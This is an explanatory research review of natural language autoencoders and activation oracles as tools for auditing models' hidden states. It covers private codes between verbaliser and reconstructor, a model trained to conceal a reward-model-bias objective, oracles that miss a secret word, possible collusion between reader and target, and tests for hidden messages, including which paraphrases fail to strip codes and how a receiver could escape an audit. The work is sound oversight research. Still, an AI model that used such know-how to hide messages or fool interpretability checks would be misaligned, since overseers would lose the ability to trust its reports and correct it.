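Nobody knows everything that a real model's activation contains, so the audit also built small models whose inputs it controlled completely. It trained eight-layer transformers on 120,000 short stories made from a template. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, with random filler sentences in between. The audit took the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending, so it cannot contain those last two facts. The audit then trained an NLA, made from two models with half a billion parameters each, to describe this activation.

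In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The explanation begins "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror" and adds that she paints and finds a shell. It scored 0.94, although only the name is right.

| Claim in the explanation | Truth | Fall in r when flipped | Result at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
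| market | forest | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| shell | bead | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

The word "paint" is the clearest sign of a code. The reconstruction depended on it more than on any other word, yet "paint" could not have been an inexact description of something the activation contained, because the activity came after the activation.

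The audit repeated the experiment with two more random seeds and then with two runs on stories set in a marketplace. All five runs, including the original, developed codes. In the template slots that carried them, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. In the marketplace stories too, one code used a slot whose true value came after the activation.

Replacing the reconstructor confirmed that these codes were private to the pair that had trained together. The share of claims in these slots that were grounded fell from 53%–89% with the original reconstructor to 8%–23% with an independent one. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. Another independent reconstructor, trained on descriptions with different phrasing and a different order of facts, gave nearly the same results.

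The experiment's design made it easy for a code to develop. The NLA's warm start used descriptions of whole stories, so the verbaliser learned to fill in all five slots even though the activation could support only three. The other two slots, activity and ending, have eight possible values each, so together they can carry up to log₂(8 × 8) = 6 bits, and their contents can match the story only by chance. The code probably used this capacity for other information that helped the reconstruction, such as details of the filler sentences, but the audit did not decode it.

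The verbaliser also gave false values for facts that it could have reported. In the marketplace stories, a probe recovered some facts from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the explanations stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. No codes appeared in five further runs, in which the target had learned to keep chosen facts easy to decode.

These results show that ordinary NLA training can produce a code without any reward for secrecy. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in larger NLAs. A real NLA's warm start teaches the verbaliser to write several specific points about each activation, though it doesn't require a value for every slot in a template. A verbaliser with nothing specific to report might fill in those points in a similar way.

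The audit found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The verbaliser's explanations included words that supposedly appeared just before the activation. At the audit's lowest threshold, 48% of these words were grounded but only 6% were true. This is weaker evidence of a code than the results from the stories, because related words can be grounded for ordinary reasons and because this measurement used only the original reconstructor.

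### The released Qwen reader

The same audit gave a very different result for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Its explanations of web text scored 0.84 on average, but almost none of their specific claims were grounded. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds because the test can miss claims that matter. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test based on reconstruction identified that topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 would give about 7.5%, but this is only a rough indication because the two tests differ so much. Flipping one claim at a time could also miss a code that repeats its message across several claims.

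The audit then changed the whole explanation to find out what the score depended on.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the content words | 4% |

A code based on exact wording would not survive a paraphrase this well. The reconstructor seems to rely on the general topic and style of the text, which the audit calls its gist. Many details may not be in the activation. A probe reading a single position recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as gist. Most of the false details in this NLA's explanations therefore look like confabulation that the reconstructor does not use, rather than a code.

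The score also favours text that looks like an explanation. When the reconstructor received the actual input text, which is correct in every detail by definition, r was only 0.27. Explanations with many false details scored far higher, partly because the reconstructor had learned to work from descriptions.

Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims did not help. The audit tried this in two ways, and the reward went up both times, but the independent test of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbaliser had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

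Denamganaï expected to find private wording in the same NLA and tested for it on 60 conversations. An outside model paraphrased each explanation, and Denamganaï measured how far this moved the reconstruction. A score of 0 means it didn't move, and 1 means it moved as far as it would if the explanation of a different conversation were used instead. The median paraphrase moved it by 0.021, while shuffling the words moved it by 0.152.

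Denamganaï interprets this as a convention about word order. But shuffling the words also destroys the text's ordinary English meaning, so sensitivity to order is not by itself evidence of a private convention.

A more direct comparison did find a small effect. When both changed the same amount of text, the outside model's paraphrases moved the reconstruction by 0.073 more than word substitutions from the verbaliser's own list of likely alternatives. The result was barely significant (p = 0.041). Of the paraphrases, 5% moved the reconstruction by more than 0.25, although a judge had confirmed that they kept the meaning, and a person could not have identified them by reading. The outside model was itself a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share some tendencies with the verbaliser. A less closely related model might have revealed a larger effect.

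### An NLA that started from false descriptions

The starting descriptions affect the content of an NLA's explanations much more than how well it reconstructs activations. The earlier example of an NLA with an implausible warm start comes from an experiment on two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. Denamganaï also discusses this experiment. The researchers first trained one NLA on Claude's normal descriptions of text snippets and the other on descriptions in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false.

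| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed almost all of the gap in FVE but left a tenfold gap in plausibility. Denamganaï points out that the false-start NLA is not an exact relabelling of the normal one, but it shows that something like the theoretical problem occurs in practice.

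The same researchers also added a useless sentence, saying that Carthage must be destroyed, to every starting description. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 steps, fewer than 1% of the explanations mentioned Carthage.

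Training affected the Carthage sentence and the false descriptions differently because only the descriptions varied with the activation. A sentence that appears in every explanation gives the reconstructor no information about which activation it came from. It also takes up part of the 150-token limit, leaving the verbaliser less room for informative text. A false claim can help reconstruction if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn. Training therefore removes text that does not help reconstruction, whether or not it is true.

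It is unclear whether the false-start NLA used a private code. Even when Claude tried to write only false statements, it usually quoted the end of the snippet correctly, and the trained verbaliser did the same. These correct endings could account for much of the score, since another NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each description, which deals with the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. In that case, the false claims may have contributed little. Alternatively, Claude's false statements may have varied with the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor may have learned the pattern. Giving the explanations to an independent reconstructor could help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers did not try this.

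### Borrowing another model's reconstructor

Denamganaï swapped reconstructors between two released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's reconstructor cannot rebuild a Qwen activation, because the two models use vectors of different lengths. Denamganaï therefore used each reconstructor to turn an explanation and several possible accounts of the conversation into vectors, then picked the account whose vector was closest to the explanation's. If an NLA's explanations carry a private code, its own reconstructor should do better at this than the other NLA's. The scores are percentage gains, measured as in Denamganaï's tests of true accounts against false rivals.

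On Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did just as well as Qwen's own, gaining 18.1% compared with 17.8%. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12.2 percentage points more than Qwen's (p = 0.008). Denamganaï concludes that the Gemma pair shares conventions that a reconstructor from outside the pair misses, and that there is no sign of the Qwen pair sharing conventions that help with this task.

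This conclusion depends on the two reconstructors being equally good readers in general. Gemma's may be better, since it belongs to a larger model. It also outperformed Qwen's own reconstructor at matching Qwen's explanations to the right conversation, by 5 to 15 points. Suppose that Gemma's reconstructor has a general advantage of q points, and that each pair's private conventions give its own reconstructor a bonus. Then

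- Qwen's bonus − q = −0.3
- Gemma's bonus + q = 12.2

Adding the two equations gives a combined bonus of about 12 points, but the equations do not determine how it is divided between the two pairs. Nearly all of it belongs to Gemma if q is 0, and each pair has a bonus of about 6 if q is 6.

Even the combined figure is uncertain. When a paraphrase replaced the true account, the difference for Gemma's explanations reversed, with Gemma's own reconstructor doing 18 points worse than Qwen's (p = 0.013). Denamganaï has no explanation for this. A private convention should help a pair's own reconstructor or make no difference, so something else must also affect these scores.

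Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin (2026), in which one model's reconstructor could still use explanations written for another. The switch lost the equivalent of about 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Much of the content of these NLAs' explanations is therefore ordinary English that any reconstructor can use. The rest could include private conventions, but it could also reflect real differences between the models' activations.

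### A code or a message from the target?

A private code is a problem for oversight even if nobody is trying to communicate in secret. In the synthetic stories, the target's weights stayed fixed while the NLA trained, so the target could not learn the code, respond to it or benefit from it. According to the audit, the term "private code" does not imply any intention. The code helped the reconstructor rebuild the activation, and the false explanations were a side effect.

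To send a deliberate message, the target would also have to change its activations according to the message, and the verbaliser would have to turn those changes into recognisable wording. A copy of the target that saw only the explanations would initially have much the same difficulty as the independent reconstructors, which could not decode the codes.

To distinguish a code between the verbaliser and reconstructor from a deliberate message by the target, an investigator could change one side at a time. One test is to train a new NLA on the same target from a different random start. A code that belonged to the old NLA should change or disappear, while any signal that the target puts into its activations would still be there, though the new NLA might not put it into words. Another test is to keep the same NLA and change the target's situation. A code between the verbaliser and reconstructor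 should keep working, whereas a deliberate message should depend on whether the target has something to convey and a reason to convey it.

The distinction becomes less clear if a developer rewards the target for clean reports. With a private code, the verbaliser would already describe some activations in unrelated, innocent wording. That could make evasion easier to learn, because training could move the target's representation of deception towards those activations. The misleading wording would then have originated in the NLA, but training would have changed the target's activations to exploit it.

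## Does it matter that reader and target come from the same model?

A reader built from its target could inherit the target's tendency to conceal something, but no experiment has clearly shown this. In the closest case, oracles became bad at naming the secret word of the model whose activations they trained on, but they probably learned this from the activations themselves. A reader built from a deliberately misaligned model described that model's hidden objective.

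### Why developers build readers from the target

Models do not share a format for hidden states. Each model's training determines which directions represent which concepts, and two models may use vectors with different numbers of dimensions. A reader that starts as a copy of the target already uses the target's format, and its later layers already turn such vectors into words. Training only has to teach it to do the same with a vector inserted from outside.

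The verbalisers for open models show how much reading an activation depends on the reader's existing weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the inserted activation vector to be much longer than a normal word embedding. They suspect that the extra length keeps it almost unchanged through the early layers, until it reaches layers that can already read it.

A reader that starts as a copy of the target inherits everything in the target's weights. If the target has learned never to mention a certain fact, the reader might keep that habit when it describes activations. Both models might also interpret a pattern in a way that the overseer does not know about. And if the target has aims that it hides from its developer, the reader may start with the same aims.

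### Oracles that could not name one word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested what happens when a developer trains an oracle on the suspect model itself. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B as targets, each to play a guessing game with one of five secret words (book, flag, leaf, moon or wave). Cooperative copies gave hints without saying the word, while strict copies also learned to refuse requests for it. They trained half of the targets only on the game and half on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversation.

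The researchers trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and one on activations from each target, using the same training questions and settings. They then asked each oracle for the secret word, using activations taken while the target was giving a hint, refusing to reveal the word, thinking about it, producing a neutral sentence or answering an unrelated question.

With cooperative targets that had trained only on the game, the oracle did worst on the model it had trained on, though one might expect it to do best there.

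| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Target with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Target with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Strict targets were harder for every oracle, and the oracles differed less on them. Training on a target with the same word still gave no reliable advantage.

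Training on any of these targets made an oracle somewhat worse, mostly on one word. The next table shows logit lens results from near the end of each oracle while it reads a cooperative target's hints. A rank of 1 means the secret word is the most likely token.

| Secret word | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on other words | Oracle trained on this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 1 | 1–34 | 97 |
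| flag | 1 | 1–13 | 247 |
| leaf | 3 | 15–367 | 8,788 |
| moon | 1 | 1–29 | 267 |
| wave | 2 | 7–48 | 252 |

An oracle's blind spot for a word also persisted when the oracle read a new model. The researchers trained more target models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On these targets, an oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse.

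The failing oracles often put most of their probability on a wrong word, so an auditor could not have used low confidence as a warning.

### Was the word still inside the oracle?

The researchers also trained linear probes on the oracles' own hidden states. While the leaf oracle read hints, a probe on its layer 33 identified the correct word out of five 93% of the time, almost the same as for the oracle trained on the original model. They conclude that the failing oracle still represents the word but does not turn it into an answer.

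The probe result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The researchers averaged the oracle's hidden states over its answer, so the probe may have recognised a typical wrong answer for each target. The probe was already about 98% accurate at layer 4, but according to the paper's appendix, the target's activations enter the oracle only at layer 18. If so, the probe at layer 4 can only have used the oracle's text or the length of its prompt.

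Two other results support the conclusion better. The oracle trained on the original model could name the words from the same activations, so the activations contained the information. When the researchers removed the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 of the failing oracles, the probability of the secret word partly recovered. Removing the changes from later layers helped less, and removing them from earlier layers did not help. Evidently the information about the word had reached the oracle, and training had changed how the oracle used it.

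### Did the oracles inherit the blind spot or learn it?

The answer depends on which weights the oracles started from, and the paper gives two descriptions. One passage calls the oracle a fine-tuned copy of its target, which would mean it started with weights already trained to withhold the word. The appendix, which is more specific, describes every oracle as an adapter on the original Qwen3-8B, with only the source of the training activations differing. If so, the oracles never contained the weights trained to withhold the word, and they must have acquired the blind spot from the activations.

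This could simply be because the oracle learned in training to ignore traces of the secret word. Fine-tuning seems to leave these traces in nearly all of a target's activations. A probe could identify a target's secret word with at least 98% accuracy even while the target did arithmetic, although it may partly have recognised other marks of each fine-tuned model. The oracle's training questions were about other subjects, so "leaf" was almost never the right answer, and responding to traces of it would only have caused mistakes. If the targets also share traces of the guessing game, learning to ignore those could explain the smaller loss on other words.

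This is a conjecture, since the researchers did not identify the exact computation behind the failure. To help test it, a developer could start an oracle from the leaf model's weights but train it only on the original model's activations. If that oracle also failed to name "leaf", the cause would have to be its starting weights.

### A reader that described its own model's objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did start a reader from a model that had learned to conceal something. Their target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. The target was then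 trained to act on 47 of the biases to get higher scores from reward models, while concealing that it was doing so.

The researchers built the NLA from this model's weights and trained it on ordinary text that did not include the synthetic documents. They applied it to nine prompts, some asking about hidden goals and others inviting a biased answer, such as a request for an omelette recipe. Its explanations generally mentioned reward-model bias more often as training progressed, apart from an unexplained spike halfway through, and some named the fictional Oxford study.

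In successful audits, the auditing agent typically got the target to show one of its biases, read the explanations across the response and found one that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a large set of learned features, was less informative. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but none for the idea that connected the biases.

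The NLA therefore revealed something that the model it started from had learned to conceal. The agent still failed in most of its attempts when it had no training data to search, so this shows only that such a reader can reveal a hidden objective, not that it does so reliably.

### What differs between the two cases

The reader and target have different training objectives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that rewarding a full description favours honesty. Their argument works for information that varies from one activation to the next, since leaving it out makes the reconstruction worse.

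The argument fails for information that is always there. Suppose that each activation is h = m + v, where m is the same every time and v varies. Subtracting the average gives

h − h̄ = v − v̄

so m drops out of the variance that FVE measures. The reconstructor can supply m through its constant shift, without any help from the explanation. A secret word that was present at constant strength would be part of m, and the verbaliser would gain nothing by naming it. An NLA trained on the leaf model could therefore fall silent about "leaf" for much the same reason as the oracle.

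The hidden motive in Haiku 3.5 probably did vary, since the explanations mentioned it most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The starting weights also differ, and they may have helped in the Haiku case. The NLA's training text did not mention the Oxford paper, but its starting weights came from a model trained on text about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge. That helps an auditor find the objective, but it is weaker evidence about what the target was computing at a particular token, because the activation may only have triggered knowledge already stored in the reader's weights. Applying an NLA built from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the misaligned version would show how much the shared weights contributed.

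A third study suggests that the reward matters more than exposure to a concealing model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) further trained existing NLAs on models that hide secret words. Their reader received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's activation at the same point in the same text. They added a bonus for naming the secret word to the verbaliser's usual reconstruction reward. The training data mixed six secret words with a larger set of word analogies.

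On seven new targets with different words, the Qwen2.5-7B reader named the secret word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. It generally mentioned the other targets' words less than 2% of the time, so it had not just learned to list likely words. The Gemma-3-12B reader improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Training on activations from concealing models made these readers better at exposing secrets, whereas nothing led the oracles to treat the secret word as an answer.

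### Readers on fine-tuned copies

A developer can also read a suspect model with a reader built before the model was fine-tuned. This reader lacks any habit that the fine-tuning added, but the model's activations have changed since the reader was trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build their NLAs from early snapshots of Claude models. They report that these NLAs transfer well to other versions, though they did not study this carefully.

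*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the best evidence that transfer can expose a secret. Its twelve fine-tuned models each hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The unchanged verbalisers named the secret word at 14% of positions for Llama-3.3-70B, 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 26% for Gemma-3-12B and 27% for Gemma-3-27B.

The verbalisers were not copying the secret word from nearby text, since it appeared in only 3 of the 384 transcripts. All three models fine-tuned from one original received the same prompts, yet explanations named the target's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The secret was often readable before the target had written anything.

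Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves activations and how much worse an NLA then reconstructs them. For the same prompt and position, they calculated

shift = squared distance between the two models' activations / variance of the original model's activations

A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning did not change the activation, and a shift of 1 means that it changed the activation about as much as activations normally differ between neutral prompts. The table gives median shifts and average changes in FVE for twenty secret-word models of each type.

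| Original model | Shift on prompts about the secret | Change in FVE on those prompts | Change in FVE on neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Reconstruction held up well except on Llama, whose verbaliser also named secret words least often. Even on Llama, FVE on the fine-tuned models was comparable to the Qwen reader's FVE on the original Qwen model.

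These were all light fine-tunes with small adapters. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had changed so much after training on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, that the original NLA was unusable on it. An older reader can therefore avoid a recently learned habit only while the target remains similar to the original model, and it gives no protection against a habit the original model already had.

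### Traits that pass through training data

Research on subliminal learning offers separate evidence that copies of a model can pass on information that people do not notice. In a typical experiment, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers. The researchers remove any references to owls and train a "student" model on the lists, and the student then starts to prefer owls too. The student picks up the trait because training on the lists changes its weights. An oracle or verbaliser that reads an activation during an audit does not learn from it in this way.

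The standard explanation assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect. The theorem states that if the student takes one small enough training step on anything the teacher has produced, its weights move towards the teacher's.

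A short calculation shows why, at least when training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs for some input change with the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. One training step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

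δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from other weights, the difference between the outputs would include much more than Jδ and the guarantee would no longer hold, though transfer might still happen another way.

### Does subliminal learning need a shared start?

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) found that transfer does not require a shared initialisation. Cloud and colleagues had also failed to find transfer between independently initialised models, which had suggested that it does. Tang and colleagues used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which let them vary the starting weights and the training data separately. Each student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal, while control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model.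 The table gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the size of the increase for those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
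| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every condition produced far more of these students than chance would. Transfer between different models was usually weak, although one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

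Some of the signal is simple enough for an unrelated model to pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. In OLMo it kept only 5% to 36%, so the pattern of the sequences mattered more there.

They also tested students that learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and copies had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the probabilities of animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from one test between Pythia models of different sizes, almost no transfer remained.

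Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue the opposite in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They claim that the trait travels through accidental connections in the weights, such as a meaningless link between owls and certain numbers, which only models that started from the same weights would share. To test this, they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. If the trait depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B.

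That is good evidence that accidental connections help. It does not show that the same starting weights are required, because teacher and student always shared them in these experiments. The two studies are easier to reconcile if shared weights make subliminal learning much stronger without being essential. Hadley and Gultepe also tested instruction-tuned models, while Tang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models without instruction tuning.

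Subliminal learning could affect a reader if a model with some unwanted trait wrote the reader's training text. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warm-start their NLAs with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, so a trait of that model could in principle reach a verbaliser for another Claude model. None of these studies tested whether a habit of concealment can pass to a reader this way.

### Suppression, shared conventions and collusion

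A reader could inherit suppression without having any aim of its own. For this to happen, the target's weights must contain a habit of withholding something, and the habit must extend from answering users to describing activations and survive the reader's training. No reader has clearly shown inherited suppression. The oracles that failed probably did not start from weights with the habit, and the Haiku NLA, which did, reported the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words. A reader copied from that model could have the same inability.

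The target and the reader share a convention if a pattern in the activations has the same meaning for both. Every working reader relies on such conventions. They become a problem if the reader describes that meaning in words that the overseer will misunderstand. The closest thing to this problem that experiments have found is the codes between verbalisers and reconstructors, which don't involve the target.

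Copies could, however, acquire a covert convention through training. Hadley and Gultepe gave some teachers a preference by adding a fixed vector to their activations at one layer. Students trained on the numbers those teachers generated learned to add a similar vector at the same layer. When the teacher's preference came from a written instruction, the students did not learn such a vector. Training on text that looks meaningless can therefore give a copy a specific internal pattern, although nobody used the pattern to send a message to a reader.

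Coordinated collusion, in which a reader deliberately protects its target, requires much more:

- The reader has an aim that a misleading report would serve, and the aim has survived its training as a reader.
- It can tell that it is reading a model it would want to protect and that an overseer will use the report.
- It can recognise which information would be damaging, often from a single activation.
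- It can withhold that information without losing much reward in training.
- If the target also has to prepare its activations, both models must settle on the same plan without discussing it.

Shared weights make some of these conditions easier to meet. Two copies could have the same aims, and each could predict the other's choices by working out what it would do itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tell the verbaliser in its prompt that it is a researcher investigating a language model's activations, so it does not have to guess what its report is for.

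The reward for reconstruction discourages collusion, but only on activations that come up in training. About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data. Activations that contain a plan to deceive an overseer would be rare there, so a verbaliser that withheld only such plans would lose very little reward. It would also get almost no practice at withholding them, so both the aim and the skill would have to come from its original weights.

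None of these studies found a reader colluding with its target. An auditor who did not know how the blind-spot oracles were trained might have suspected collusion, since they confidently gave wrong answers about one model's secret but could still read others. The test with two secret words counts against this. An oracle protecting the target should have withheld both words, but the tested oracle gave a much higher probability to the word it had not been trained on.

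## How can hidden messages be detected?

An overseer can look for a hidden message by comparing how much two models learn from the same text or activation. If a model that might know a code learns much more than an equally able model that doesn't know it, the text or activation probably contains a hidden message. Such comparisons have detected planted messages in text, and researchers have run simpler versions on activation readers. The comparisons also raise false alarms, mostly because one model is better at reading the text or activation.

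### Why there is no innocent sample

The older approach compares suspect messages with innocent ones. Cachin's definition compares their probability distributions, while practical detectors are trained on texts with and without hidden messages. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) points out that such detectors depend on the texts and encoding methods in their training data. A detector that can tell human from machine writing may also be unable to tell a model's coded text from its ordinary text.

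The overseer has no samples of a model's written reasoning, or of its activations, that are known to be free of hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues add that normal reasoning varies so much between models that samples from one model may not show what is normal for another. OpenAI's o3, for example, has used strange wording that could be a code or a harmless result of its training. Asking another language model whether a text looks suspicious doesn't solve this, because a code can look normal and harmless text can look odd. A coded NLA explanation might not stand out either, since ordinary explanations already contain many false claims.

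### What a message is worth to its receiver

Anwar and colleagues look at what a message allows its receiver to do. They compare the suspected receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The auditor chooses a question Y with known answers and a way to score responses, such as accuracy. Both models answer first from background information X alone, then again after reading the possible message Z.

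Let U(Y | X) be the best average score that a given kind of reader can achieve from X. The usable information in Z for that reader is the improvement from adding Z:

I(Z → Y | X) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing Δ by I_receiver gives a normalised gap. It is 0 if both models gain equally and 1 if only the receiver gains.

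Suppose a receiver and a sentinel each guess whether a model's instructions mentioned a test, and half of the instructions did. Without the model's text, both are right 50% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 30/40 = 0.75, which means the sentinel misses three quarters of the accuracy that the receiver gains from the text.

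Usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on who is reading. An encrypted letter contains as much mutual information as the original but is useless without the key. Processing can also increase usable information, as translating a French letter does for someone who can't read French. Similarly, an NLA explanation can give a person more usable information than the activation it came from.

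The measure can detect a code that no statistical test on the text would find, provided the receiver acts on it. Even a one-bit message can produce a large gap if it changes the receiver's answers. A message that is irrelevant to the question produces no gap, however long it is.

### Tests with planted codes

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on maths, science and logic questions. One copy of the model, the receiver, read this reasoning in plain text, while another, the sentinel, read a version with some words in a simple cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. When the sentinel was a weaker model and few words were in cipher, the gap was negative, because the reasoning helped the weaker model more than it helped the receiver.

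The researchers then trained small models to keep track of a coin while using codewords for heads and tails. When the receiver had learned four codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that had learned none of them and 0.29 with one that had learned two. The gap was about zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model. Letting the sentinel reason for longer also reduced the gap, because it worked out the codewords more often.

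In a third experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher, and the gap grew as training continued. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's messages, or that GPT-5 has stricter guardrails. If the first explanation is right, a model closely related to the receiver makes a poor sentinel, because the gap could be small even when people and other models cannot read the message.

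The choice of question matters as much as the choice of sentinel. The cipher in the first experiment left digits unchanged, so the gap stayed near zero when the question was about the answer to a maths problem, since the digits were enough to answer it. The gap rose sharply when the question was whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated.

One experiment checked that an open signal would not cause a false alarm. A model learned to indicate loan decisions through the tone of its summaries. Both this model and an ordinary one could predict about 88% of the decisions from the tone, so the trained model had no advantage.

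### What the gap misses

An auditor who asks the wrong questions will miss a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, some message produces no gap on any of them. Adding questions can therefore reduce the number of messages that escape detection, but not to zero. They also prove that a message can be useless during the audit and useful later, if the receiver has to combine it with something that appears only after deployment. A receiver that waits until after the audit to act on a message would escape detection for a similar reason.

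A receiver could also deliberately ignore the message while being tested. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than ordinary underperformance, because a receiver that gained nothing from the text would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to do about as well as the sentinel, whose identity the auditor can keep secret.

False alarms come mainly from a weak sentinel. In one example, the text is a noisy clue to the answer and contains no code. A capable receiver gets 69% of the answers right, while a sentinel that always gives the same answer gets 50%, so there is a 19-point gap. Trying several sentinels helps, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. Even then, the gap shows only that the receiver can use something the sentinel can't, not that anyone meant to hide it.

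### What paraphrasing reveals

Paraphrasing is a test that takes fewer resources. *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning* proposed having a trusted, weaker model reword a stronger model's text before other copies of the stronger model read it, which removes several kinds of hidden code. To detect hidden messages this way, an auditor checks whether the text becomes less useful after rewording.

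To test for a code in a model's reasoning, researchers collect reasoning from the finished model, paraphrase it, and train one copy of the earlier base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the second copy does worse, the original wording may have contained a code. Anthropic used a version of this test on Claude Opus 4.6. Anwar and colleagues object that neither result is conclusive. The copies could perform equally because there was no code or because the code survived paraphrasing, and the second could do worse because paraphrasing removed a code or because it damaged the reasoning.

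One test used summaries of loan applications. Each summary contained a hidden code for the applicant's nationality, which determined the loan decision. A model that had learned the code predicted the decision from the summary. Guessing would be 50% accurate, and predictions based only on the applicants' finances could be about 70% accurate.

| How the summary carried the message | Original | Mild paraphrase | Strong paraphrase |
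|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| One of two similar words | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Whether it raised invented risks | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six codes. The strong one disrupted all four codes that used formatting or wording, but a judge found that it also changed the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the mild one. In one case, the strong paraphraser turned annual expenses into monthly expenses.

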